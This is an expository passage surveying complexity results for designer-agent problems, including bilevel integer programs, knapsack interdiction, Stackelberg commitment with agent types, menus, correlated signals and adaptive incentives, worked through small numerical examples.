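In most of the problems so far, the agent had an easy task, so the designer could quickly predict the outcome of any one scheme. But an agent that packs containers or plans delivery tours has an NP-hard task, so even predicting the outcome of one scheme may take too long.

Suppose an agent fills a container of capacity 10 from five items of sizes 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, each worth as much as its size. The designer may ban two items and wants to minimize the agent's total value.

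| Banned items | Agent's best packing | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 + 3 or 6 + 4 | 10 |
| 7 and 6 | 5 + 4 | 9 |
| 7 and 4 | 6 + 3 | 9 |
| 6 and 3 | 5 + 4 | 9 |
| 4 and 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Any other pair | 7 + 3 or 6 + 4 | 10 |

The best scheme bans the two smallest items. Confirming that this limits the agent to 7 requires checking that no packing of the other three is better. This is quick for three items, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for long lists of items whose sizes have many digits.

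If the agent's own task is hard, the complexity class of the design problem changes. Sugishita and Carvalho state that, for integer programs, the decision problem is in NP whenever the agent's constraints have a quickly recognizable feature that guarantees the agent can find its best response in polynomial time, because the checker can then find that response too. If the agent's problem is NP-hard, the checker would have to show that no better response exists, and no short certificate for that is known.

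### A choice that defeats every reply

The standard problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy concerns a logical formula $F$ whose variables belong to two parties:

$$\exists s\;\forall t\;\; F(s,t) = 0.$$

Can the designer choose truth values $s$ that make the formula false for every $t$ the agent chooses? One example is the formula with four clauses: "$s_1$ or $t_1$", "$s_2$, or not $t_1$", "not $s_1$, or $t_2$", and "not $s_2$, or not $t_2$".

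To turn this into a design problem, give the agent a payoff $v$ of 1 if it satisfies all four clauses and 0 otherwise. The designer wants $v$ to be as small as possible. With every variable equal to 0 or 1, the agent maximizes $v$ subject to

$$s_1 + t_1 \ge v, \quad s_2 + (1-t_1) \ge v, \quad (1-s_1) + t_2 \ge v, \quad (1-s_2) + (1-t_2) \ge v.$$

| Designer's $(s_1, s_2)$ | A reply $(t_1, t_2)$ that satisfies every clause | Agent's payoff |
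|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | None | 0 |

The designer can choose (0, 0), because the first clause then requires $t_1$ to be true and the second requires it to be false. Clauses with only two terms are easy to check, but with three terms per clause, the agent's task can be as hard as 3-SAT.

Here the designer changes what the agent is able to do. Sugishita and Carvalho show that the designer can achieve the same with rewards alone. In their version, the agent picks its own copies of $s_1$ and $s_2$, so its options are the same whatever the designer chooses. The designer attaches a reward of $4s_i - 2$ to setting the $i$-th copy to 1, which is a bonus of 2 if $s_i = 1$ and a penalty of 2 if $s_i = 0$. Satisfying the formula brings the agent only 1, so it always does best to copy the designer's values. For example, if the designer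 chooses (0, 0), the agent could satisfy all the clauses by setting its second copy to 1, but the penalty of 2 would outweigh the gain of 1.

Jeroslow also proved in 1985 that bilevel linear programs are complete for the second level when every variable must be 0 or 1. According to Sugishita and Carvalho, this is true even if every number in the program is −1, 0 or 1 and the designer wants to minimize what the agent maximizes. Unlike the knapsack problem, these programs are therefore hard even without long numbers.

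For variables that may be any whole number, the question stayed open for over 40 years. Jeroslow's proof already implied that the problem is at least as hard as the second level, but the best solution might have had too many digits to write down. Sugishita and Carvalho ruled this out in July 2026. Their proof uses a finite list of moves for the agent's problem. A response is optimal exactly when no move on the list leads to another permitted response. The list can be exponentially long, but each move has few digits. The inequalities that describe optimal responses therefore have few digits too, which limits the number of digits in the best solution.

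### Which restrictions make the problem easier

Sugishita and Carvalho also classify the problem's complexity when some part of it has a fixed size. In the table below, "second level" and "NP" mean the problem is complete for that class, and "P" means it can be solved in polynomial time.

| Variables | No restriction | Few designer variables | Few agent variables | Few agent constraints | Few variables in all |
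|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any whole numbers | Second level | Second level | NP | NP | P |
| Whole numbers from 0 up | Second level | Second level | NP | Second level | P |
| Binary | Second level | $\Delta_2^p$ | NP | Second level | P |
| Continuous | NP | NP | P | P | P |

Limiting the agent to a few variables helps because an algorithm by Hendrik Lenstra then finds its best response in polynomial time. Limiting the designer to a few whole numbers does not help, since a single number can again hold all its yes-or-no choices, this time as binary digits. The number 5, for example, stands for the choices 1, 0, 1. One constraint on the agent's side,

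$$2^{r-1}s_1 + 2^{r-2}s_2 + \dots + s_r = \theta,$$

makes the agent unpack the number $\theta$ into $r$ truth values.

A designer with ten binary variables, on the other hand, has only 1,024 schemes. It could evaluate them one by one with an oracle for NP, a hypothetical solver that answers any question in NP in one step. The class $\Delta_2^p$ contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with such an oracle. The design problem is complete for this class even if the designer has nothing to choose and only wants to predict the agent. In the proof, the agent picks the satisfying assignment that comes last in dictionary order, and the question is whether its final digit is 1. Predicting an optimizing agent's choice can thus be harder than finding out whether the agent can succeed.

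When the agent has few constraints, the complexity of the design problem depends on whether the agent's variables may be negative. A single capacity limit on binary variables gives the agent a knapsack problem, and the design problem stays at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The design problem drops to NP if all the numbers are also −1, 0 or 1.

Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024) prove in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* that the problem is also hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy when the variables are continuous rather than whole numbers and the objectives are polynomials.

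### Knapsack problems with two parties

Caprara, Carvalho and colleagues (2014) study three ways to interfere with an agent that packs a knapsack in *A Study on the Computational Complexity of the Bilevel Knapsack Problem*. In the first, due to Scott DeNegre, the designer removes items by packing them into its own knapsack, and the agent packs what is left. In the second, the designer and the agent share a knapsack, and each controls some of the items. In the third, which *Approximation Algorithms for Interdiction Problem with Packing Constraints* (2022) credits to Dempe and Richter, the designer only sets the knapsack's capacity. All three problems are complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even the third, where the designer chooses just one number.

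DeNegre's version is still hard when every ban counts equally, as in the example with five items. *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2024) treats this case, where the question is whether the designer can forbid a limited number of items so that every remaining packing is worth less than a stated goal.

If all the numbers are small, the agent's knapsack problem is easy and the design problems fall into lower complexity classes. DeNegre's version becomes NP-complete, while the other two can be solved in polynomial time. However, DeNegre's version is the easiest of the three to approximate. Caprara and colleagues give an algorithm that gets as close as desired to its optimum, but prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm comes within any constant factor of the optimum in the other two.

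Completeness for the second level also limits the use of integer programming, a standard method for solving such problems exactly. Integer programming is in NP, so an integer program of polynomial size could express these problems only if the second level equaled NP. *A fast combinatorial algorithm for the bilevel knapsack problem with interdiction constraints* (2023) notes this for DeNegre's version.

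### A general theorem

Grüne and Wulf prove in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* that, for a large class of NP-complete problems, choosing the minimum-weight set of options to forbid is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A problem belongs to this class if satisfiability can be reduced to it in a way that preserves the solutions themselves, as well as whether any exist.

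The textbook reduction from satisfiability to vertex cover turns a hard interdiction problem about a formula into a hard interdiction problem about a network. The network has two points for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false". Every cover of the required size contains exactly one point from each pair, and these points give a satisfying assignment. Every satisfying assignment also extends to such a cover. Forbidding one of these points is therefore equivalent to forbidding the truth value it represents.

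Grüne, Henke and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Stackelberg Pricing Games*, extend the approach from bans to incentives. In their knapsack example, the designer and its competitors each own some of the items. The designer offers the agent an incentive $i(e)$ for packing its item $e$, from which it earns $p_L(e)$. The agent's value for the competitors' items is $p_F$. The designer solves

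$$\max_i\; p_L(X^*) - i(X^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad X^* \in \arg\max_X\; i(X) + p_F(X),$$

where $X$ ranges over the packings that fit. The problem is complete for the second level, and so are its counterparts for more than 50 other agent tasks, including the travelling salesman problem. Requiring the incentives to be nonnegative makes no difference.

In an MDP without a budget cap, maximizing net payoff was easy for a designer who could attach bonuses to actions. The knapsack version is harder partly because an incentive for one item rewards every packing that contains it. If the designer could instead pay only for one complete packing, it would need to solve just two ordinary knapsack problems, one to find the best joint total and one to find what the agent could earn alone.

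In the proof, the problem is one of pricing. For each variable $s_i$, the designer sells two products, "true" and "false", and the agent buys the cheaper one or, if both cost too much, takes a free substitute. The designer also sells one last product, which the agent can replace with a free alternative only if it finds values $t$ that satisfy the formula.

With the four clauses above, each of the designer's products is worth 4 to the agent. Suppose the designer charges 3 for "$s_1$ false" and "$s_2$ false", and 4 for everything else. No $t$ satisfies the formula, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding the last product, and the designer collects 3 + 3 + 4 = 10. If the designer instead charged 3 for "$s_2$ true" and 4 for "$s_2$ false", the agent would find the reply (1, 0) and use the free alternative, leaving the designer with 6. Lowering the last product's price to 3 would raise the designer's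 total to 9. In general, the designer can collect the full amount exactly when there is some $s$ for which no $t$ satisfies the formula.

### Two separate difficulties

The designer's search can be hard even when the agent's task is easy, and vice versa. Poss and colleagues study a decision-maker whose choice must withstand anything an adversary might do. Both their choices enter the constraints linearly, and the decision-maker cannot affect the adversary's options.

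| | Adversary picks continuous amounts | Adversary picks whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker picks continuous amounts | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision-maker picks whole numbers | NP-complete | Second level |

If only the adversary's choices must be whole numbers, a "no" answer has a short certificate. When the decision consists of $n$ amounts, the certificate is a set of at most $n+1$ adversary replies that together rule out every possible decision, and a linear program can check that they do. The problem reaches the second level of the polynomial hierarchy only when both parties have whole-number choices.

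*Escape Sensing Games* (Boehmer, Han and colleagues, 2024) separates the difficulty of the designer's task from that of the agent's task within one model. The designer sends a convoy of ships, called targets, through a channel one after another. The agent controls a row of sensors, such as pirate boats, each of which can catch only certain targets and has to recharge after each catch. The designer orders the targets to save as much of their total value as possible. The agent sees the order and then decides which sensor catches which target.

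Suppose one sensor can catch only targets A and B, worth 5 and 4, and must let at least one target pass between catches. If A and B pass one right after the other, the agent catches only A and the designer loses 5. If another target passes between them, the agent catches both and the designer loses 9.

Deciding whether the agent can catch every target in a given order is NP-complete. This does not imply that the designer's problem is hard, because the best orders might be ones for which the agent's response is easy to compute. Boehmer and colleagues therefore prove separately that finding the best order is NP-hard, even when the agent can compute its best response in linear time and the sensors recharge in three steps. They suspect that the full problem is harder than NP, but leave this open.

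### What the designer can certify

A designer who cannot compute the agent's best response cannot, in general, verify by calculation that a penalty or ban is enough. In the container example, a packing worth 8 would refute the claim that banning 4 and 3 limits the agent to 7, and anyone could check that packing by addition. The claim has no such simple proof, and if claims of this kind always had short proofs, NP would equal coNP, which few complexity theorists believe.

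The difficulty of the agent's task is an obstacle to predicting its behavior exactly, but sometimes the designer needs only a bound. A loose bound is enough when the designer can set penalties of any size at no cost. The bound has to be tighter when penalties cost money or the designer can only ban options.

One way to get a bound is to let the agent take fractions of items, which makes its problem easy and never lowers its total. In the container example, the bound is 10 for every pair of bans, so it can't be used to identify the best pair or prove that it is best. *Proximity-based approximation algorithms for integer bilevel programs* (2024) describes a common heuristic that chooses the scheme in this relaxed problem and then computes the agent's true response to it. In the container example, the heuristic might pick any pair, including one that leaves the agent with 10.

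### Using a solver as an oracle

One reply to this argument is that the designer doesn't have to compute best responses itself. It can use a solver to find them, or run the agent under a proposed scheme and see what it does.

In the escape sensing experiments, an integer-programming solver found the agent's best response for up to 10,000 targets within a minute, even though the task is NP-hard. But finding the designer's best order exactly took about nine hours for nine targets. Although each order can be evaluated quickly, the designer has to choose among all of them, and 75 targets can pass in about $10^{109}$ orders.

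Boehmer and colleagues then built a local search around the solver. The search repeatedly swaps two targets, uses the solver to find the agent's best response to the new order, and usually keeps the swap if the designer gains. With seven targets and three sensors, its average result equalled the optimum, and it took under a second, compared with about two minutes for the exact method. With 75 targets and ten sensors, a more thorough version saved an average value of about 16 in one setting, while a random order saved about 6. The thorough version ran for nearly eight hours, and it is not known how close its result was to the optimum.

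In theory, the work also splits into searching for a scheme and checking it. With an oracle for NP, checking a scheme takes one query, and the designer's problem becomes a search like those in NP. If a polynomial number of queries were always enough to find the best scheme, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy would be no larger than $\Delta_2^p$, which complexity theorists doubt.

The designer learns less from querying the agent than from running an exact solver. A solver that runs to completion rules out every better response, whereas the agent's behavior shows only one response it found. The agent may later find a better one, or may have reasons to hide what it would do.

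### An agent that misses the optimum

The other reply is that a real agent has limited computing power too. Unless P equals NP, an agent that runs in polynomial time cannot find an exact best response in every case, so the second-level theorems apply to an idealized opponent. If the designer knows which polynomial-time algorithm the agent uses, it can check any proposed scheme by running that algorithm on it, so the decision problem is in NP rather than at the second level.

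Boehmer and colleagues also consider sensors that do not coordinate, each of which catches the first target it can. A simulation is enough to predict what these sensors will do, but the designer's problem is NP-complete even if each sensor can catch only one target. It is easier in practice, though, and an integer program found the best order for 25 targets and three sensors in about five minutes on average. The agent often gains less than 20% by coordinating its sensors, so in those cases the simpler model is fairly accurate.

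The simpler model can be badly wrong if the agent is better than the designer assumed. Suppose the designer expects the agent to fill its container greedily, always adding the largest item that fits. Banning only the item of size 3 seems to work, because the agent packs the 7 and has no room for anything else. But a better optimizer packs the 6 and the 4 and gets 10, so the ban achieves nothing against it. Testing a ban against a weak solver is therefore little help in predicting how a stronger agent will respond, even when the test is exact.

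Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt (2022) use the term "decision uncertainty" in *A Brief Introduction to Robust Bilevel Optimization* for a designer's uncertainty about how the agent will react. *Robust Bilevel Optimization for Near-Optimal Lower-Level Solutions* (2019) develops one way to handle it, in which the designer prepares for every response within a set tolerance of the agent's optimum. The designer then doesn't need to know the agent's algorithm, only how far the agent might fall short. But these responses still include the exact optimum, so checking a design still requires ruling out harmful responses that nobody has found.

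A small error by the agent can also change the outcome greatly, because the designer's total can jump where the agent is nearly indifferent between choices. *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem* (2022) gives an example with continuous variables in which the agent violates its own constraints by a tiny amount. The resulting error in the designer's solution can be arbitrarily large, and shrinking the violation does not reduce it.

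## Several agents, or one agent with unknown motives

Designers often set one scheme for many people who want different things, or for a single agent whose motives they do not know. Researchers model both cases with a list of agent types, each with its own reward function and usually a known probability. Computing how one type would respond to a given scheme is no harder than for a single agent with known motives. But the same scheme must apply to every type, and a change that makes one type behave well may make another behave badly.

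### Combinations of responses

In the two-by-two game used earlier to illustrate commitment, the designer plays U with probability $p$. The designer gets $1+p$ if the agent plays L and $3+p$ if the agent plays R. The agent gets $p$ from L and $1-p$ from R. In a version with two agent types, this agent is type 1, and the designer is equally likely to face type 2, which gets 0.8 from L whatever the designer does and $p$ from R.

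| Type 1 plays | Type 2 plays | Values of $p$ that allow this | Designer's best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | L | 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.8 |
| L | R | 0.8 or more | 3 |
| R | L | 0.5 or less | 2.5 |
| R | R | None | – |

The designer could get 3.5 against type 1 alone and 4 against type 2 alone. Since no value of $p$ makes both types play R, the best it can do against the pair is 3, by always playing U.

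Once the designer fixes a combination of responses, one linear program finds the best commitment that produces it, just as with a single agent. But with $\tau$ types and $k$ actions per type, there are $k^\tau$ combinations. Two types with 50 actions each have 2,500 combinations, which a computer can go through quickly, while 20 types with four actions each have about a trillion.

A designer with only two actions of its own can avoid this enumeration. As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, a type with $k$ actions changes its response at most $k-1$ times. A hundred types with ten actions each therefore produce at most 900 values of $p$ at which any response changes, and the designer can check the intervals between them one by one. In the hard cases, the designer has many actions and the agent has many types.

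### A reduction from independent set

Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that finding the best mixed strategy to commit to is NP-hard when the agent has many possible types. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) showed that even a good approximation is hard to compute. The proof starts from the independent set problem, which is to find the largest group of points in a network with no links between them.

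Each of the network's $n$ points becomes both an action for the designer and a type of agent, and all types are equally likely. The agent chooses between A, which gives the designer 1, and B, which gives it 0. If the designer plays the action for point $v$ with probability $p_v$, the agent of type $v$ gets

$$n\,p_v \;\text{ from A,} \qquad\qquad 1 + n^2 \sum_{w \text{ linked to } v} p_w \;\text{ from B.}$$

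Type $v$ therefore chooses A only if $p_v$ is at least $1/n$. If a neighbouring point also had probability at least $1/n$, B would be worth at least $1+n$ to type $v$, while A can never be worth more than $n$. So two linked types cannot both choose A. Conversely, if the designer picks $k$ points with no links between them and plays each with probability $1/k$, all $k$ of those types choose A. The designer's best average is therefore the size of the largest independent set divided by $n$.

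Take a network in which a hub is linked to three outer points, which have no links to one another.

| Designer's commitment | Types that choose A | Designer's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always the hub | Hub | 0.25 |
| Hub and one outer point, half each | None | 0 |
| All four points, a quarter each | None | 0 |
| The three outer points, a third each | Three outer points | 0.75 |

David Zuckerman had proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the largest independent set in a graph with $n$ vertices within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$, for any constant $\epsilon > 0$. The reduction extends this result to the designer's problem, with the number of types $\tau$ in place of $n$. For 1,000 types and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the factor is about 500.

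A simple algorithm achieves a factor of $\tau$, provided that the designer's payoffs are never negative. The designer computes the best commitment against each type alone, evaluates each of these commitments against the whole population, and adopts the best. Some type contributes at least $1/\tau$ of the optimum, and the commitment made for that type gets at least as much from that type. In the network with the hub, this method may return a commitment to a single point, which gives a third of the optimum. Letchford and colleagues thus establish that the best polynomial-time algorithm does hardly better than planning for one type and ignoring the others.

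### Planning for the worst type

A designer that doesn't know how likely each type is might plan for the type that is worst for it. Letchford and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which the designer can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 against every type from games in which, whatever it does, some type leaves it with 0. This holds even if the agent has only four actions, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any approximation factor unless P = NP.

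Their proof starts from 3-SAT. For each of $n$ variables, the designer has one action that stands for "true" and one for "false". The agent's types impose two kinds of condition on the designer's probabilities:

- For each variable, one type chooses an action worth 0 to the designer if the variable's two actions together have a probability above $1/n$. Since all the probabilities add up to 1, each pair must get exactly $1/n$.
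- For each clause, one type chooses an action worth 0 to the designer unless some action that makes the clause true has a probability of at least $1/n$.

If the designer splits a variable's probability of $1/n$ between "true" and "false", neither action reaches the threshold, so the variable satisfies no clause. The designer can secure 1 only by following a truth assignment that satisfies every clause. For the four clauses from the section on bilevel linear programs, it can do this by playing "$x_1$ false", "$x_2$ true" and "$x_3$ true" with probability 1/3 each.

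Planning for the worst case is also NP-hard if the designer knows only a range for each of the agent's payoffs. Letchford and colleagues left open whether this version can be approximated well. They showed that no approximation factor is achievable if several payoffs depend on the same unknown quantities, again assuming P ≠ NP.

### Offering a menu

The designer can also offer several commitments and let the agent pick one. In the two-by-two game, suppose it offers $p = 0.2$ and $p = 0.8$. Type 1 can get 0.8 by picking the first and playing R, or by picking the second and playing L. Type 2 can get 0.8 from either. If both break ties in the designer's favor, type 1 picks 0.2, type 2 picks 0.8, and both play R. The designer's average rises from 3 to 3.5. Offering 0.18 and 0.81 instead would remove the ties and lower the designer's average by only 0.005.

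Gan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, study menus in a model that covers both commitment games and contracts. For commitment games, they prove that the best menu is as hard to approximate as the best single commitment. For any constant $\epsilon > 0$, it is NP-hard to guarantee a fraction

$$\frac{1}{|\Theta|^{1-\epsilon}}$$

of the optimum, where $|\Theta|$ is the number of types. Yet the problem takes polynomial time if each item on the menu can be a lottery over commitments.

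With lotteries, the agent first reports a type $\theta$. The designer then recommends action $a$ with probability $\pi(a;\theta)$ and commits to a strategy $x^{a,\theta}$, which the agent sees before it acts. The designer needs only one strategy for each report and recommendation. If a lottery contained two strategies with the same recommended action, the designer could replace them with their average. An honest agent's expected payoff would stay the same because it is linear in the strategy. An agent that lied about its type could not gain from the change, because it could no longer choose a separate action for each strategy.

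The designer must also make honesty worthwhile. If $V(x,a;\theta)$ is what type $\theta$ gets from action $a$ under strategy $x$, then for every pair of types $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$\sum_a \pi(a;\theta)\,V(x^{a,\theta},a;\theta) \;\ge\; \sum_a \pi(a;\theta')\,\max_{a'} V(x^{a,\theta'},a';\theta).$$

These conditions multiply one unknown, $\pi$, by another, $x$. Gan, Han and colleagues replace the product $\pi(a;\theta)\,x^{a,\theta}$ with a single new variable. Every payoff in a commitment game is linear in this variable and $\pi$, so the problem becomes a linear program. In their general model, it becomes a convex program. For twenty types with four actions each, the designer has to find 80 strategies and their probabilities, without going through the trillion combinations of responses. Lotteries make this possible because mixing two lottery menus produces another lottery menu, whereas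 averaging the commitments in two ordinary menus can change what the agent does.

Payments in contracts have no upper limit, so an exact optimum may not exist, because the designer can keep improving the result by making payments larger and less likely. In that case, the algorithm gets as close to the best value as the designer wants.

### Several agents at once

If there are several agents, they play a game among themselves after the designer commits. That game may have many equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. Even if the agents are certain to play the equilibrium that is best for the designer, finding that equilibrium is NP-hard.

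Conitzer and Korzhyk show that private signals make the problem easy. The designer draws a full list of actions $s$, one for itself and one for each agent. It plays its own action and tells each agent only that agent's action. Let $F(s)$ be the designer's payoff, $f_i$ the payoff of agent $i$, and $s_{-i}$ the actions of everyone else, including the designer. The best probabilities $p(s)$ solve one linear program:

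$$\max_p \sum_s p(s)F(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s_{-i}} p(s_i,s_{-i})\big[f_i(s_i,s_{-i}) - f_i(s_i',s_{-i})\big] \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } i,\, s_i,\, s_i',$$

with the $p(s)$ forming a probability distribution. The constraints say that no agent gains by replacing a recommended action $s_i$ with another action $s_i'$. The same program without the designer's objective, but with constraints of this kind for the designer too, describes what game theorists call correlated equilibria. A designer that can commit needs no incentive to keep its word, so its own constraints drop out.

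Conitzer and Korzhyk illustrate this with the manager of a wildlife refuge, a lion and a photographer. The manager goes to one of two open places, A or B. The lion can go to either place or hide, and it wants only to avoid people. The photographer can go to either place or stay at home. She gets 2 for finding the lion, 1 for staying at home and 0 for a wasted trip. The manager gets 1 if the lion comes into the open and 2 if it comes to the manager's location.

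The manager's best plan is to toss a coin to choose her own place, signal the lion to go to the other, and signal the photographer to stay at home. Both follow their signals, because the lion is safe and the photographer would find it only half the time if she went out. The manager gets 1, whereas without signals she can get at most 1/2. If she chooses between the places at random, the lion hides. If she always goes to A, the lion can go to B at most half the time, because the photographer would go there too if it went more often.

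With one agent, signals add nothing, because the designer can do just as well by always giving the most profitable recommendation. With many agents, the program's size becomes a problem because it has a variable for every combination of actions. If the designer and each agent have two actions, there are 2,048 variables for ten agents and over $10^{15}$ for fifty. The program can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, but that table grows just as quickly.

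Sauerberg and Oesterheld add payments to this setting. Without signals, the problem is NP-hard with only two agents, even if the designer chooses only the payments. In the proof, the agents pick points from opposite sides of a two-sided network and gain by picking linked points. If either agent picks any one point with a probability above $1/k$, the other can exploit this. The designer does well only if the network contains $k$ points on each side with every possible link between them, and deciding whether it does is NP-complete. Under these payoffs, no payment is profitable for the designer.

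When the designer can send signals, a linear program again finds the best scheme for any number of agents. The designer only has to pay each agent for following the recommendation it receives, and payments that depend on everyone's actions would do no better. If the designer must commit to a single action of its own, it solves one such program for each action it could take.

The order of commitments also affects the difficulty. Suppose the designer commits first, then one agent commits to an action and payments of its own, and a second agent responds. When everyone commits to definite actions, linear programs find the designer's best scheme. The designer can promise the second agent a huge payment for hurting the first if the first departs from the plan. The threat makes the first agent follow the plan, so the designer never has to make that payment. When the parties can commit to randomized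 strategies, finding the best scheme is NP-hard. Sauerberg and Oesterheld leave open the case of definite actions with more than two agents.

### Payments when types are unknown

A designer that commits to one definite action and cannot pay the agent has an easy problem, even with many agent types. It looks up how each type would respond to each action, then picks the action that gives it the best average payoff. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the problem becomes hard when the designer can also pay.

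Their proof treats the designer as a shop that sets prices for several items, and the agent as a customer who wants only one of them. Each type of agent values the items differently. For example, suppose the designer receives 100 whenever the agent takes any item, and an agent that values an item at 7 receives $-100 + 7 = -93$ for taking it. If the designer promises to pay 95 for this action, it keeps 5 and the agent nets 2, as if the agent had bought the item for 5. Finding the best payments therefore means finding the most profitable prices. Lowering the price of one item may attract one type of agent but also draw another away from a more expensive item.

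Patrick Briest's proof that this pricing problem is hard relies on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It assumes that, for some $\delta > 0$, some problem in NP has no randomized algorithm that runs in time $2^{O(n^\delta)}$. The 2026 refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis do not settle whether this assumption is true, because a running time can grow more slowly than every exponential and still exceed $2^{n^{0.9}}$.

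Signals don't help here because the shop has no action of its own to coordinate with the customer's. But payoffs are linear in the payments, so the lottery menus of Gan, Han and colleagues apply. A shop that lets customers choose between lotteries over price lists can compute a nearly optimal menu in polynomial time.

Sometimes the designer's own circumstances vary while the agent's payoffs are known. Conitzer and Sandholm studied a designer that has $K$ equally likely types and must announce in advance a definite action for each. They proved that choosing the best actions is NP-hard by a reduction from vertex cover. In the reduction, the designer's actions are the points of a network, and the agent can either take a safe action worth 0 or bet on a link. A bet wins 1 if the designer's action is not an end of that link, and the payoffs can be set so that it loses $K$ otherwise. The designer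 gets 1 if the agent plays safe and 0 if it bets.

Suppose $K = 2$ and the network is a ring of four points. If the designer's two types play points 1 and 3, exactly one end of every link is played, so any bet is worth $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 - \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = -\tfrac12$ and the agent plays safe. If the types play points 1 and 2, the agent bets on the link between 3 and 4 and always wins. In general, the designer gets 1 exactly when some set of $K$ points touches every link. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the proof still holds when payments are allowed, because paying the agent not to make a winning bet would cost the designer everything it could gain.

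If each of the designer's types can randomize, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. In a triangle with $K = 1$, no single point touches all three links, but playing each point a third of the time hits an end of any given link two thirds of the time, so no bet is worthwhile. Randomizing lets the designer cover links with fractions of points, and a linear program finds the best fractions.

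### Incentives that adapt to the agent

A designer that deals with the same agent repeatedly can learn the agent's type along the way. This matters in the behavior modification problem of Savas and colleagues, in which the designer has to lead a short-sighted agent of unknown type to a target state. The designer minimizes the expected total bonus it would pay to the most expensive type.

Suppose the agent has to make two moves to reach the target. Type A needs a bonus of 5 for the first move and 1 for the second, while type B needs 1 and then 5. (The bonuses have to be slightly higher to break ties.) If the designer posts fixed bonuses, it has to offer 5 for each move, so it pays 10 to either type. If it can adapt the bonuses, it first offers 1 for the first move. Type B accepts, and the designer then offers it 5 for the second move. Type A reveals its type by staying where it is, and the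 designer then offers it 5 and then 1. Either way the designer pays 6, the same as if it had known the type from the start.

Savas and colleagues' PSPACE-hardness result concerns adaptive schemes like this one. Each offer can both influence the agent's behavior and test its type, and the best offer depends on which types remain possible. With 20 types, there are about a million possible sets of remaining types. The proof starts from a version of satisfiability with many alternating choices ("is there a first value such that for every second value there is a third …?"). It closely follows an older proof about control problems in which the controller cannot see the state.

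With fixed bonuses, the problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because one can compute each type's response and the expected payments from a list of bonuses in polynomial time. Savas and colleagues use a version of the travelling salesman problem to prove that the problem remains NP-complete even without chance events. It is also NP-complete when the designer may reward only one action in each state, even if each type's rewards are the same in every state. A retailer that gives discounts only on purchases above a certain total is under this kind of restriction. In both proofs, leading the agent to the target cheaply may require finding out its type on the way.

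Bollini and colleagues found the reverse for a designer that knows the agent's rewards but cannot see its actions. In that setting, fixed payments are harder to optimize than adaptive ones. That designer could compress the history into one number, but a designer that doesn't know the agent's type needs the history as evidence about the type, and this evidence does not compress in the same way.

The problem becomes easy if one type always demands the most. Write

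$$d_\theta(s,a) = \max_{a'} R_\theta(s,a') - R_\theta(s,a)$$

for the bonus that makes type $\theta$ indifferent between action $a$ and its favorite action in state $s$. A type is dominant if its $d_\theta(s,a)$ is at least as large as every other type's, for every state and action. In the example neither type is dominant, because A demands more for the first move and B demands more for the second. If a dominant type exists, the designer can plan as though it were certain to face that type. Any scheme that works on the dominant type also works on the others, and since the designer minimizes its worst-case cost, learning that the agent is cheaper would not improve the result.

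A linear program then computes the cheapest plan. Its variables are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. A second program picks a plan with the shortest expected journey from among the cheapest ones, because the designer could otherwise choose actions that cost nothing but take the agent in circles.

Savas and colleagues use a short-sighted agent to keep the notation simple, and show that the problem is no easier if the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead. Planning ahead can also defeat the adaptive scheme in the example. A type B agent that looks ahead would refuse the first offer, collect 5 for a move it would have made for 1, and leave the designer believing it is type A.

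### Commitment when both parties act

In the behavior modification problem, the designer influences the agent only through bonuses. In a stochastic game, which extends the MDP to two parties, both act in every state, and the designer commits to a strategy for the whole game. Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, classifies the difficulty by how much of the past the designer can remember and whether it can send signals.

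| Designer's memory | With signals | Without signals |
|---|---|---|
| Current state only | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A fixed number of past steps | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Everything | Left open, with an approximate algorithm | NP-hard |

Signals now matter even with a single agent. In a variant of one of Letchford's examples, the agent can stop at once, which gives the designer 0 and the agent 1, or go on to a second state. There the designer chooses up or down and the agent chooses left or right. Up and left gives the designer 2 and the agent 0.1. Down and right gives the designer 0 and the agent 2. The other combinations give both 0.

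Without signals, the designer gets nothing. The agent chooses left only if the designer almost always plays up, but then the agent can expect at most 0.1 in the second state, so it stops at the start. With signals, the designer plays up half the time and reveals its choice to the agent only once they reach the second state. The agent can expect $(0.1 + 2)/2 = 1.05$ from going on, so it does, and the designer gets 1 on average. The signal has to wait until the second state because the agent would stop if it learned at the start that the designer would play up.

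Limited memory makes the problem hard because the designer has to use one promise for several purposes. In the reduction from 3-SAT, a clause is drawn at random, and the designer can gain something there only if the agent expects the right treatment in a later state that belongs to one of the clause's variables. The right choice in that state is "true" for some clauses and "false" for others, but a designer that remembers only the current state has to make the same choice for all of them. If the designer can remember a few steps, the proof adds that many empty steps before the later state, so that the designer has forgotten the clause by then.

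This argument fails if the designer remembers everything, because it can then keep a different promise for each clause. Without signals, the problem is still NP-hard, by a reduction from the knapsack problem. The agent decides at the start whether to enter the game or leave with a loss of $W$. If it enters, chance picks one of several items, and the designer can earn from an item by threatening the agent with a loss there. Each threat makes entering less attractive, so the designer must choose the most valuable set of threats that together reduce the agent's payoff from entering by no more than $W$.

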